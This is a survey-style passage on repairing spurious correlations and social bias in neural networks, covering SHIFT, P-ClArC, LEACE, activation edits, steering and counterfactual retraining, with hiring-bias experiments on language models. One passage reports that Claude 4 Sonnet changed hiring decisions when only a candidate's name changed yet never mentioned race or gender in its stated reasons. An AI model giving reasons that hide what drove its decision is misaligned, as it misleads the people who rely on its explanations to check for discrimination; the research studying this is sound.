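| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

SHIFT raised profession accuracy by almost 27 points and worst-group accuracy by more than 50 points. It also lowered accuracy on the two groups in the training data from 99.3% to 92.5%. As with the Squares network, an engineer who looked only at benchmark accuracy would have rejected the repair.

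Retraining only the linear classifier recovered some of this loss and also helped the other two groups, although the training data was as biased as before. With the gender features gone, the classifier had to fit the labels using other differences between the biographies, mostly profession.

Marks and colleagues also tried to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could make sense of almost none of them. Other machine learning researchers gave the neurons most involved in this task an average interpretability rating of 36 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for the features. Marks and colleagues then gave neurons an advantage by using the balanced data to pick the 55 that contributed most to the classifier's dependence on gender. Removing those left worst-group accuracy at 41.5%, so whether they edited neurons or features mattered more here than the information they used to choose which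 ones to remove.

Choosing 55 features with the balanced data gave the same profession accuracy as choosing them by inspection. In this test, human judgement replaced the gender labels that an engineer would otherwise need. The worst-group figure of 62.9% is inconsistent with the rest of its row, because with four groups of equal size another group would need an accuracy above 100%. The figure is therefore not reliable evidence that people chose better features than those chosen using the labels.

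An alternative, the keyword classifier, compares each biography with 20 words, such as "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation", and uses only the 20 similarities to classify it. This method doesn't require inspecting the model, but someone has to know in advance which concepts should count.

The people who applied SHIFT needed only the lowest grade of understanding, because they had to recognise that a feature was about gender but did not have to explain how the features combined to produce an answer. They also knew that gender was the planted fault, which presumably made such features easier to recognise.

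### Replacing the human judge

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the inspection with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model read the five passages that activated a feature most and the words the feature promoted, then rated how strongly the feature related to each concept from 0 to 4. After the researchers adjusted the instructions, the model's agreement with their own ratings was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model often missed connections that people saw.

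They also found that SHIFT needs fewer autoencoders than Marks and colleagues had used. With 16 autoencoders of the original kind, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 59% to 88%. It reached 90% with a single autoencoder of a newer kind, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.

With the larger model Gemma-2-2B, however, Karvonen and colleagues' classifier relied mostly on profession from the start, so they reversed the test and deleted profession features to make it better at predicting gender. The amount of bias also depended on batch size. When they trained the classifier on large batches of examples, its answers matched gender less than 55% of the time, and they had to use smaller batches to get a bias worth removing. An engineer whose classifier has this bias might therefore fix much of it by changing the batch size, without using an explanation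 of the network.

### When the dictionary lacks the feature

SHIFT can only delete features that the dictionary contains. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) showed this in *Decoding Dark Matter* by cutting the dictionaries for Pythia-70M to an eighth of their size. Worst-group accuracy after SHIFT was then only 48.6%, and retraining the classifier raised it to 57.1%. The classifier could still use gender information in the part of the activations that the dictionary did not describe.

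To fix this, they trained the autoencoders further on text similar to the task. Starting from five biographies, they retrieved 8 million tokens of related text from a general collection. The small dictionaries then reached 78.8%, or 88.5% with a retrained classifier. For full-size dictionaries, they report a rise from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining the classifier. That comparison may be too favourable. They chose features using the balanced data, but their figures for the ordinary dictionaries are identical to those Marks and colleagues got by human inspection. When they retrained the classifier, the gain was only half a point.

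Adding more features does not always help. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight autoencoders for one layer of Pythia-70M and deleted the 20 features most related to gender. They measured how much of the possible improvement in accuracy each method achieved. On professors and nurses, one large autoencoder achieved 4.7%. Eight autoencoders with different random starting weights achieved 2.1%, probably because they had learned the same gender features several times and deleting 20 left many of the copies. When each autoencoder instead learned what the previous ones had missed, the eight achieved 6.6%.

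By the same measure, the figures from Marks and colleagues come to 86%. They used autoencoders throughout the model, trained on 2 billion tokens instead of 100 million, and deleted 55 features instead of 20. SHIFT's success with professors and nurses is therefore little guide to how well it will work with a weaker dictionary or fewer deleted features.

### Faster selection and larger models

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines a dictionary with the idea behind sparse last layers. Its method, CircuitLasso, fits a regression that predicts the label from the autoencoder features at one layer, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. A person then inspects the features with nonzero weights. The regression replaces SHIFT's gradient calculations, so the model has to run only forwards.

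Selecting features took 36.5 seconds instead of 257.6 for Pythia-70M, and 107.4 instead of 908.4 for Gemma-2-9B. These times exclude the human inspection of 41 to 71 features, which probably takes longer than the selection. A regression of this kind tends to give weight to only one of two nearly identical features, so a copy of a gender feature could escape inspection.

Their comparison on larger models is more informative than the time saved. Each cell gives profession accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

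| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9%, 24.4% | 69.6%, 4.1% | 70.8%, 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5%, 76.0% | 72.8%, 43.7% | 77.1%, 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5%, 75.8% | 77.5%, 50.5% | 81.5%, 69.8% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1%, 89.0% | 94.2%, 92.4% | 96.0%, 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, then retrained | 94.2%, 88.7% | 95.1%, 92.9% | 96.9%, 91.5% |
| Keywords | 83.3%, 67.7% | 90.1%, 86.8% | 94.7%, 91.5% |

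On the Gemma models, deleting features removed the dependence on gender. After SHIFT, the answers matched gender only 51.6% of the time for the smaller model and 52.8% for the larger. But the old classifier could not make good use of the remaining features, and most of the gain in profession accuracy came from retraining it. Retraining is an optional last step in SHIFT, but it is close to necessary for these models.

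On Gemma-2-9B, the largest model in this comparison, the keyword classifier also did almost as well as dictionary features, which had a clear advantage on the small model that Marks and colleagues studied. Using a short list of relevant words, it equalled the best worst-group accuracy and came within about two points of the best profession accuracy, without anyone examining features.

### Rewriting one layer from a cleaned example

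All of these edits delete a feature wherever it occurs. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, instead change a layer's weights so that an image with the spurious feature produces the same output as a cleaned copy of it. They can do this with a single pair of images.

Suppose a layer has one output, equal to the lesion signal plus twice the signal from a coloured patch beside it, so its weights are (1, 2). A lesion alone gives the input (1, 0) and the output 1. Adding a patch changes the input to (1, 1) and the output to 3, but the output should still be 1. The most obvious correction subtracts 1 from each weight, leaving (0, 1). The output for the patched image is then correct, but a lesion without a patch gives 0 instead of 1.

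Yang and colleagues avoid this by accounting for the layer's usual inputs. They sum *kk*ᵀ over all inputs *k* to get a matrix *C*, then change the weights along *C*⁻¹*k*\*, where *k*\* is the input to correct. If the layer's inputs are eight lesions without a patch and one with a patch, *C* has the rows (9, 1) and (1, 1), and *C*⁻¹*k*\* is (0, 1). The correction changes only the weight for the patch, so the weights become (1, 0) and the layer outputs 1 for both kinds of image.

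Yang and colleagues use an explanation method, Integrated Gradients, to choose which layer to edit. They gradually change the corrupted image into the cleaned one and, for each layer, divide the resulting change in the prediction among the layer's activations. The shares in every layer add up to the same total, so the layers are comparable. They weight the shares by the direction of the edit and pick the layer with the largest result. They choose a layer again after each edit, and stop when the gap between the predictions for the two images is small enough or overall accuracy has fallen too far.

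They tested this on skin photographs in which only harmless lesions had coloured patches beside them, using ten cleaned images for the edits.

| Network | All test photographs | Without patches | With patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 |
| Trained further on 20 cleaned images | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 |
| Last layer edited | 79.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 |
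| Layer chosen by explanation | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 |

The edit almost closed the gap, but only by making the network worse on photographs with patches. The network did not get better at classifying lesions without patches.

Most of the benefit came from the edit rather than the choice of layer, since always editing the last layer cut the gap to 4.5 points. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of half a point, which suggests test sets of about 200 photographs, so the remaining 3 points may come from only a handful of images. On CIFAR-10, with a planted pattern and one cleaned image, editing the last layer cut the gap from 5.58 points to 2.23, and editing the chosen layer cut it to 1.86. P-ClArC cut the gap to 0.23 points, but it also reduced the network's accuracy on clean pictures in the affected class from 94.4% to 16.9%.

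### Choosing an edit

P-ClArC is a reasonable first attempt when an engineer can collect images with and without the feature, ideally in pairs, and cannot do any training. Delzer and Bender included it in their comparison of repair methods partly because it needs so little computation, though it still requires group labels. The engineer should measure accuracy on clean images immediately after applying it. If accuracy has dropped, or if the feature is legitimate for some classes, the conditional version is safer, provided the detector or the predicted class reliably identifies the inputs that need correcting.

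A sparse last layer allows a narrower edit when a feature is wrong for only one class. It also suits someone who wants to look through a short list of features without already suspecting one. SHIFT is better for a language model when every training example follows the spurious pattern and a good dictionary already exists. An engineer using SHIFT should plan to retrain the final classifier, but should try a keyword classifier first if the relevant concepts are easy to list. Rewriting a layer makes sense when someone can convincingly remove the unwanted feature, such as a patch on skin, from an image but has only a few images.

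These edits do not suit the pneumonia networks, because information about the hospital was spread over most of the X-ray and no single vector or cleaned patch would capture it. They are also a poor choice when a network has learned little besides the spurious feature. After its repair, the skin network still misclassified almost four in ten lesions without patches, and it could improve only by learning to use other evidence.

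## Reducing social bias in language models

Race and gender can influence a language model through a name, a pronoun, a college or a style of writing, so removing any one of these cues is not enough to remove their influence. But testing for that influence is fairly easy, by changing only the name in a document and checking whether the model's output changes.

### Measuring bias with paired inputs

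Economists measure discrimination in hiring by sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same test on 14 language models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real American job postings. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They gave the models one profile at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

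The gap is the share of White-named candidates accepted minus the share of Black-named candidates accepted. Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer do not affect it. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference is 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43. The last column below is calculated from the counts.

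| Model | Released | Only White name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Gap (points) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names. The 13 newer models either favoured Black names or had no clear gap, and most of them also favoured women.

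Names can affect a model's answers even when the gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the differences went both ways and almost cancelled out. Some of them may have nothing to do with race, since any change of name can change a close decision. Comparing pairs of White names would show how many.

The direction of a gap also depends on which output researchers measure. In the interview test, GPT-4o-mini accepted women more often than men, by 1.85 points. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had the same model and four others estimate salaries for matched résumés, and all five gave the male versions higher estimates on average. For GPT-4o-mini acting as a recruiter, the difference was $899. The male versions also differed in wording, such as "technical lead" instead of "people manager". With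 identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

### Why anti-bias prompts failed

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies had found that this worked, but Karvonen and Marks suspected in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) that those tests were too simple. They gave models 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

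With only these instructions and a résumé, four open models had race gaps of less than about 2 points. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

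Karvonen and Marks could not explain why the details had this effect. They suspected the passages about diversity on Meta's careers page, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted those passages. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not help detect the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its reasons.

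Part of the explanation may be that the simple test was too easy to pass. Gemma-2 27B accepted 95.2% of candidates in it, so the gap between races in acceptance rate could be at most 9.6 points, even if every rejected candidate had the same race. With the realistic details, it accepted 79.6%, and Mistral's rate fell from 86.9% to 39.7%. More candidates were then borderline, so a small preference could change the answer.

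Language models' hiring preferences seem to come mainly from the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and norms. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after these stages. The advantage for women and for Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew about two and a half times. But the weight on qualifications also rose, by a factor of 3.4 to 4.5, because the untuned models had responded little to anything in the profile. Much of the growth in bias may therefore reflect models becoming more responsive to the whole profile.

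### Editing the race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks next edited the open models' activations. To find a direction for race, they ran each model on a separate set of short, artificial scenarios and computed each layer's average activations for the Black versions and for the White versions. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each neuron's difference by that neuron's standard deviation, and scaled the result to a length of 1. They found a gender direction in the same way.

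The edit resembles P-ClArC, which moves activations to the average of clean examples. Neither race is the clean case, so Karvonen and Marks moved the activations to the midpoint between the two groups. If *u* is the direction and *b* is the midpoint of the two groups' average positions along it, then the edited activation is

*v*′ = *v* − (*u*·*v* − *b*)*u*

Suppose a layer has two neurons with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and the groups' average activations are (4, 3) and (1, 1). The difference is (3, 2), and dividing it by the standard deviations gives (3, 4), which scales to *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The groups' average positions along *u* are 4.8 and 1.4, so their midpoint *b* is 3.1, and the edit moves every input to position 3.1 along *u*. The model applies this edit to every word in every layer.

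Across all the models and prompts that Karvonen and Marks tested, the remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the gap when résumés had no names but listed membership of an alumni network. Before the edit, models favoured alumni of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over alumni of Georgetown and Emory. College names also carry other information, such as prestige, but the direction came from scenarios about other subjects, so this result is good evidence that the direction is related to race.

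The table shows the cost. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Candidates accepted before | Candidates accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

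The acceptance rates are for the realistic setting and are averaged over four anti-bias instructions. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in these rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain Gemma-3 12B's rise of 13.5 points. Single instructions produced gaps of up to 15 points, but the largest average gaps were about 12. Raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would add half the race gap and half the gender gap, or at most about 12 points. The edit must therefore also have made this model more lenient in general, which an employer who checked only the gap would miss.

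Their tests covered two races and two genders, and the prompts had no detailed job descriptions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that a related edit, which changes activations, reduced bias against that dialect in six models and worked better than fine-tuning. On one measure, though, the models' preference for standard English fell by only 7% to 21%.

### Anthropic's steering experiments

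An earlier attempt with a sparse autoencoder had more mixed results. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet using 29 features that seemed related to social bias or politics, adding between −20 and 20 times a feature's direction to the model's activations. It measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal stereotyped answers.

Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 changed the model's answers without much effect on MMLU accuracy. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, sometimes until the model was unusable. The range was the same for all 29 features.

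Even within the range from −5 to 5, features had effects the researchers had not expected. Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from the bottom of that range to the top raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9. Correcting one fault in an image model can also make another worse.

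The labels describe the text in which a feature is active, so a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias may not control gender bias in the answers. SHIFT, the method for repairing the professor-nurse classifier, avoids part of this problem by first estimating each feature's effect on the output. Adding a large constant to every activation can also create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. Karvonen and Marks's edit instead moves activations to a point between two ordinary groups.

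Steering with a feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" gave the best result. At a factor of 5, it lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and age bias by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. However, in a small comparison on political questions, ordinary prompts were about as precise as steering.

Later work found both benefits and drawbacks to steering. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering the small model Phi-3 Mini to refuse harmful requests also lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, which compares a commercial steering tool with prompting, found that steered text tended to lose coherence. But *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) improved results on both BBQ and MMLU by combining several steering directions computed from contrasting examples rather than taken from an autoencoder.

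Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, deleted a feature instead of amplifying it. They asked Gemma-2 2B to invent patients who abused cocaine, and 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and deleting the feature most closely linked to Black patients lowered it to 46%. However, deleting such features did not reliably reduce bias with real clinical notes. The feature linked to Black patients was also active on words such as "cocaine" and "incarceration", so deleting it may have removed more than information about race.

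### Gender in debiased word vectors

All these results depend on a bias measure, and an edit can lower the measured bias while leaving much of the actual bias in place. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, made this objection to methods for debiasing word vectors, the lists of numbers that language systems use to represent words. Those methods measured a word's gender bias by its position along the direction from "she" to "he". One of them, by Bolukbasi and colleagues, removed all the measured bias from words that are not inherently gendered by setting their position to zero.

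Suppose "nurse" has the vector (−2, 3), "receptionist" (−2, 2.5) and "captain" (2, −3), where the first number is the component along the gender direction. Debiasing changes them to (0, 3), (0, 2.5) and (0, −3). All three now have a bias of zero, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". Someone who knows that "receptionist" was associated with women can make a good guess that "nurse" was too.

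Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, as measured before debiasing, and had an algorithm divide their debiased vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. A second method, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors with most of the gender information in one removable number.

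| Test | Bolukbasi and colleagues: before | After | GN-GloVe: ordinary vectors | Debiased vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the methods mostly hide the bias. They did not measure its effect on a real task, but they point out that a program sorting résumés could learn to prefer men from such associations even if it never saw a word like "he".

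### What linear erasure guarantees

The "she" to "he" direction is only one clue to gender, and researchers later developed methods to remove every clue that a linear classifier could use. *LEACE* (2023) proves that all these clues are gone if and only if the average activations are the same for every group.

A linear classifier's average output for a group depends only on the group's average activations. Varying the output around that average cannot lower the expected error under the usual error measures, such as logistic loss. So if men and women have the same average activations, the best linear classifier gives everyone the same output.

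Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the part related to gender, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. Karvonen and Marks's edit does not meet LEACE's condition. In the example with two neurons, it moves the groups' averages to (2.98, 1.64) and (2.02, 2.36). The averages have the same position along *u* but still differ, so a linear classifier could distinguish the groups.

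LEACE's developers tested it on professional biographies, using activations from the language model BERT. After they applied LEACE, linear classifiers predicted gender no better than chance. For each profession, they also measured the difference between the shares of men and women whose profession a classifier correctly identified, and combined these differences into one number.

| Profession classifier | Accuracy | Gender gap |
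|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, then refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier to the edited activations undid about two thirds of the improvement, even though gender was no longer linearly available. This can happen because LEACE makes averages equal for all men and all women, but not for men and women in the same profession. Suppose 80 of 100 women are nurses and 20 are professors, with the numbers reversed for men. After LEACE, one neuron could have these average activations:

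| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 5 | 8 |
| Professors | 0 | 3 |
| Everyone | 4 | 4 |

The overall averages are equal, as LEACE guarantees, but anyone who knows a person's profession can use this neuron to guess their gender. A classifier that treats high values as a sign of nursing will also recognise male nurses more easily than female ones. The edit also reduces accuracy, because most nurses are women with a value of 5 and most professors are men with a value of 3, and these values are close together.

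He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that if a task and an attribute are correlated, an edit cannot make the groups' averages equal both overall and within each task label unless it also removes the linear information about the task. In tests with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, information about the attribute within task labels survived LEACE in every model. Their variant makes the averages equal within each label instead. It keeps more of the task information, but anyone can still guess a person's gender from their profession as well as the correlation allows.

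LEACE's guarantee also holds exactly only for the data used to compute the edit, and it does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for every woman, 1 for half the men and −1 for the other half. The average is zero for both women and men, so LEACE would change nothing, but checking whether the activation is zero reveals everyone's gender. Later layers of a deep network are nonlinear and could make the same check.

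### Representing an attribute and using it

Gonen and Goldberg tested whether debiased word vectors still represent gender by checking whether it could be recovered from them. To test whether a model uses gender, researchers can compare its outputs on paired inputs that differ only in gender.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found a model that seems to represent race without using it in its decisions. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, with a Black name on one application in each pair and a White name on the other. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names, and its decisions differed in only 22 pairs. But inside the model, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through most of the layers and shrank to almost nothing in the last one.

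They then added this difference, multiplied by up to 40, to the activations for White applicants whom the model had approved. In some middle layers, this turned almost all of the 32 approvals into rejections. Adding the difference between two sets of White names or two sets of Black names had much less effect. Steering the activations for Black applicants in the opposite direction also changed few decisions. In another model, Qwen2.5 14B, decisions were easier to change for Black applicants than for White applicants.

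This shows that the information can affect decisions, but not that it normally does. The difference was about 1% as large as the activations before it was multiplied, and about 40% as large in the strongest edit. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about a fair score on one set of prompts. Karvonen and Marks's models were also nearly fair until the prompts included a company's details. Searching the activations for a responsible feature would not have helped Tripathy and Buckmann, because the sparse autoencoders they tried found none specific to race.

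In hiring and lending, the aim is usually that the model should not use race or gender, and paired tests in realistic settings check this directly. Removing the model's representation of race or gender is a stronger safeguard. It makes sense when an organisation shares activations with others and cannot control what they train on them. He and colleagues considered this situation for hospitals that share data computed from X-rays.

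Removing all information about race or sex from a medical model can do harm, because some conditions are more common in some groups. Ahsan and Wallace therefore wanted a model to ignore race only where it is irrelevant, such as when looking for evidence of a disease in one patient's notes. A general assistant also needs to represent gender to use the right pronouns. An edit like Karvonen and Marks's suits these cases better than permanent removal, because an operator can switch it on for screening résumés and leave it off for everything else.

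## Retraining a network to use other evidence

A network that has learned little besides a spurious feature needs further training, but training on the same images with the same loss function would reproduce the fault. An engineer can change the loss to penalize reliance on the feature, or change the data so that relying on it leads to errors.

### Penalising the gradient in marked regions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, change the loss. Someone marks the pixels that should not matter in a training image, and the loss then includes a penalty on the gradient at those pixels:

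*L* = −Σₙₖ *y*ₙₖ log *p*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙᵢ (*A*ₙᵢ ∂/∂*x*ₙᵢ Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first part is the usual classification error, where *y*ₙₖ is 1 if image *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *p*ₙₖ is the network's predicted probability for that class. In the second part, *A*ₙᵢ is 1 if someone has marked pixel *i* of image *n* and 0 otherwise, so only marked pixels add to the penalty. The last part is the ordinary penalty on large weights θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

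Suppose each image has two pixels, one from a handwritten digit and one from a grey patch in the corner. In the training data, both are 1 when the digit is a 7 and −1 when it is a 3. The network computes the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the logistic function turns this into the probability *p* that the digit is a 7. The gradient in the penalty is then *w*ᵢ(1 − 2*p*). The table compares two pairs of weights on an image of a 7, with the patch marked and λ₁ set to 1.

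| Weights (digit, patch) | Score | Classification error | Gradient penalty | Score if the patch changes to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 4 | 0.018 | 8.36 | −2 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0.018 | 0 | 4 |

Both networks fit the training data equally well. The ordinary weight penalty favours the first, because 1² + 3² is less than 4², but the gradient penalty favours the second. When the patch changes, the first network misclassifies the 7 as a 3 and the second does not.

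Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a patch in a random corner. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. The same network reached 96% test accuracy on digits without patches. With the patches marked, its test accuracy returned to that level.

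They could not choose λ₁ by its accuracy on validation images, because these normally have the same misleading patches as the training images. They recommend raising λ₁ until the classification error and the gradient penalty are about the same size. Setting λ₁ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference.

People do not have to mark every image. In a set of tiny coloured pictures, a rule about the corner pixels and a rule about the top row predicted the class equally well, and the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners in about 1,000 pictures, 5% of the data, made it switch to the top-row rule. Marking 50 pictures was enough if every training batch included some of them.

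If nobody knows which pixels to mark, the computer can mark those with the largest gradients, and a second network is trained not to rely on them. An expert then decides which network uses better evidence. On the digits with patches, the second network already reached the ordinary accuracy.

XMD, an interactive tool for text classifiers, uses a similar penalty. It shows people which words drove a prediction, collects their corrections on a web page, and updates the model so that its explanations agree with those corrections.

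### Penalising sensitivity along a concept vector

Marking pixels does not work for a feature that is spread over the whole image, such as brightness, because the marks would cover the valid evidence too. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, move the penalty inside the network. Their method, Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC), adds this term to the loss, multiplied by a chosen strength:

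(∇ₐ*f* · *h*)²

Here *h* is the concept vector for the spurious feature, and ∇ₐ*f* is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations of one layer. Their dot product is the sensitivity described earlier. The earlier example had a gradient of (3, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), which gave a sensitivity of 1, so the penalty is also 1. If training changes the gradient to (4, −3), the sensitivity becomes 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The network still uses both neurons, but a small step along the concept vector no longer changes its output.

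The layers up to and including the one with the concept vector have to stay frozen. Otherwise, retraining could move the feature to a different direction, where the penalty would no longer apply.

The table shows how accurately a VGG-16 network classified images that contained a spurious feature. The first three features were added deliberately, and the fourth was already in the data, where people with a visible collar were mostly dark-haired men.

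| Task and spurious feature | Unrepaired | Marked pixels | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays, brightness | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Skin lesions, message hidden in the pixel values | 34.9% | 42.8% | 49.0% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, timestamp | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Blond hair, collar | 82.8% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 92.6% |

Marking pixels worked well for the collar but did not help with brightness. P-ClArC, which projects the feature out of the activations, did about as well as RR-ClArC on two tasks but damaged the network that detected blond hair. RR-ClArC lowered that network's accuracy on clean images by at most 1.9 points, but it lowered the accuracy of two other networks by up to 5.5 points.

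RR-ClArC can also correct a single class. Dreyer and colleagues had added the timestamp to photographs of tench, a kind of fish, and they applied the penalty only to that class. The network kept its accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", where digits are legitimate evidence, whereas P-ClArC lowered accuracy on those classes.

### Adding counterfactual images to the training data

Both penalties require someone to know what the fault is. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes a network whose fault was unknown. The network classified ovarian follicles in rat tissue. Toxicologists count these follicles to test whether a chemical harms reproduction. A growing follicle has more layers of granulosa cells around the egg than a primordial one, but LRP heatmaps did not highlight these layers. The network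 was evidently using something else, and the heatmaps did not show what.

Growing follicles are usually larger than primordial ones, and counterfactual images showed that the network had learned to classify follicles by size. To change the network's answer from "primordial" to "growing", the image generator enlarged the follicle and left the cell layers unchanged.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds altered copies of training images to the training data. A generator changes each image until the network switches its answer. A teacher, who can be a human expert, compares the original and altered images and decides whether the object's class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. The engineer then trains the network further on the enlarged set and can repeat the process.

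In the Squares data, for example, the network relies on the background. Given a dark square on a bright background, the generator darkens the background, and the network's prediction changes to "bright". The teacher sees that the square is still dark, so the new image joins the training set as a dark square on a dark background, a group that had only eight images. Relying on the background gives the wrong answer for this image, so training on it pushes the network towards using the square.

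If the object did change class, the 2023 version also added the image, with its new label. Delzer and Bender discard these images because most of them fall into groups that are already large.

CFKD's results depend heavily on the generator. A poor generator adds nearly invisible noise that flips the classifier's answer without revealing the fault. Better generators use a diffusion model, trained on similar images, to keep the changes realistic. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tested four generators in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. The table gives the average group accuracy after CFKD with each one.

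| Generator | Squares | Tissue |
|---|---|---|
| None (unrepaired network) | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| ACE | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| DiME | 51.1% | 48.4% |
| FastDiME | 88.1% | 50.8% |
| SCE | 94.5% | 78.7% |

SCE, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, comes from the same research group as CFKD. On the tissue images it was the only generator that helped.

The correct labels come from the teacher. A human teacher can accept or reject the change in each pair of images on a web page, or draw a box around a whole cluster of similar changes. Most published results instead use an oracle, a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Bender and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that this suits experiments but not real use, because anyone who had such data should train the network on it directly. On a milder version of Squares, a human teacher improved the network less than the oracle did,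 and a teacher that answered at random ruined it.

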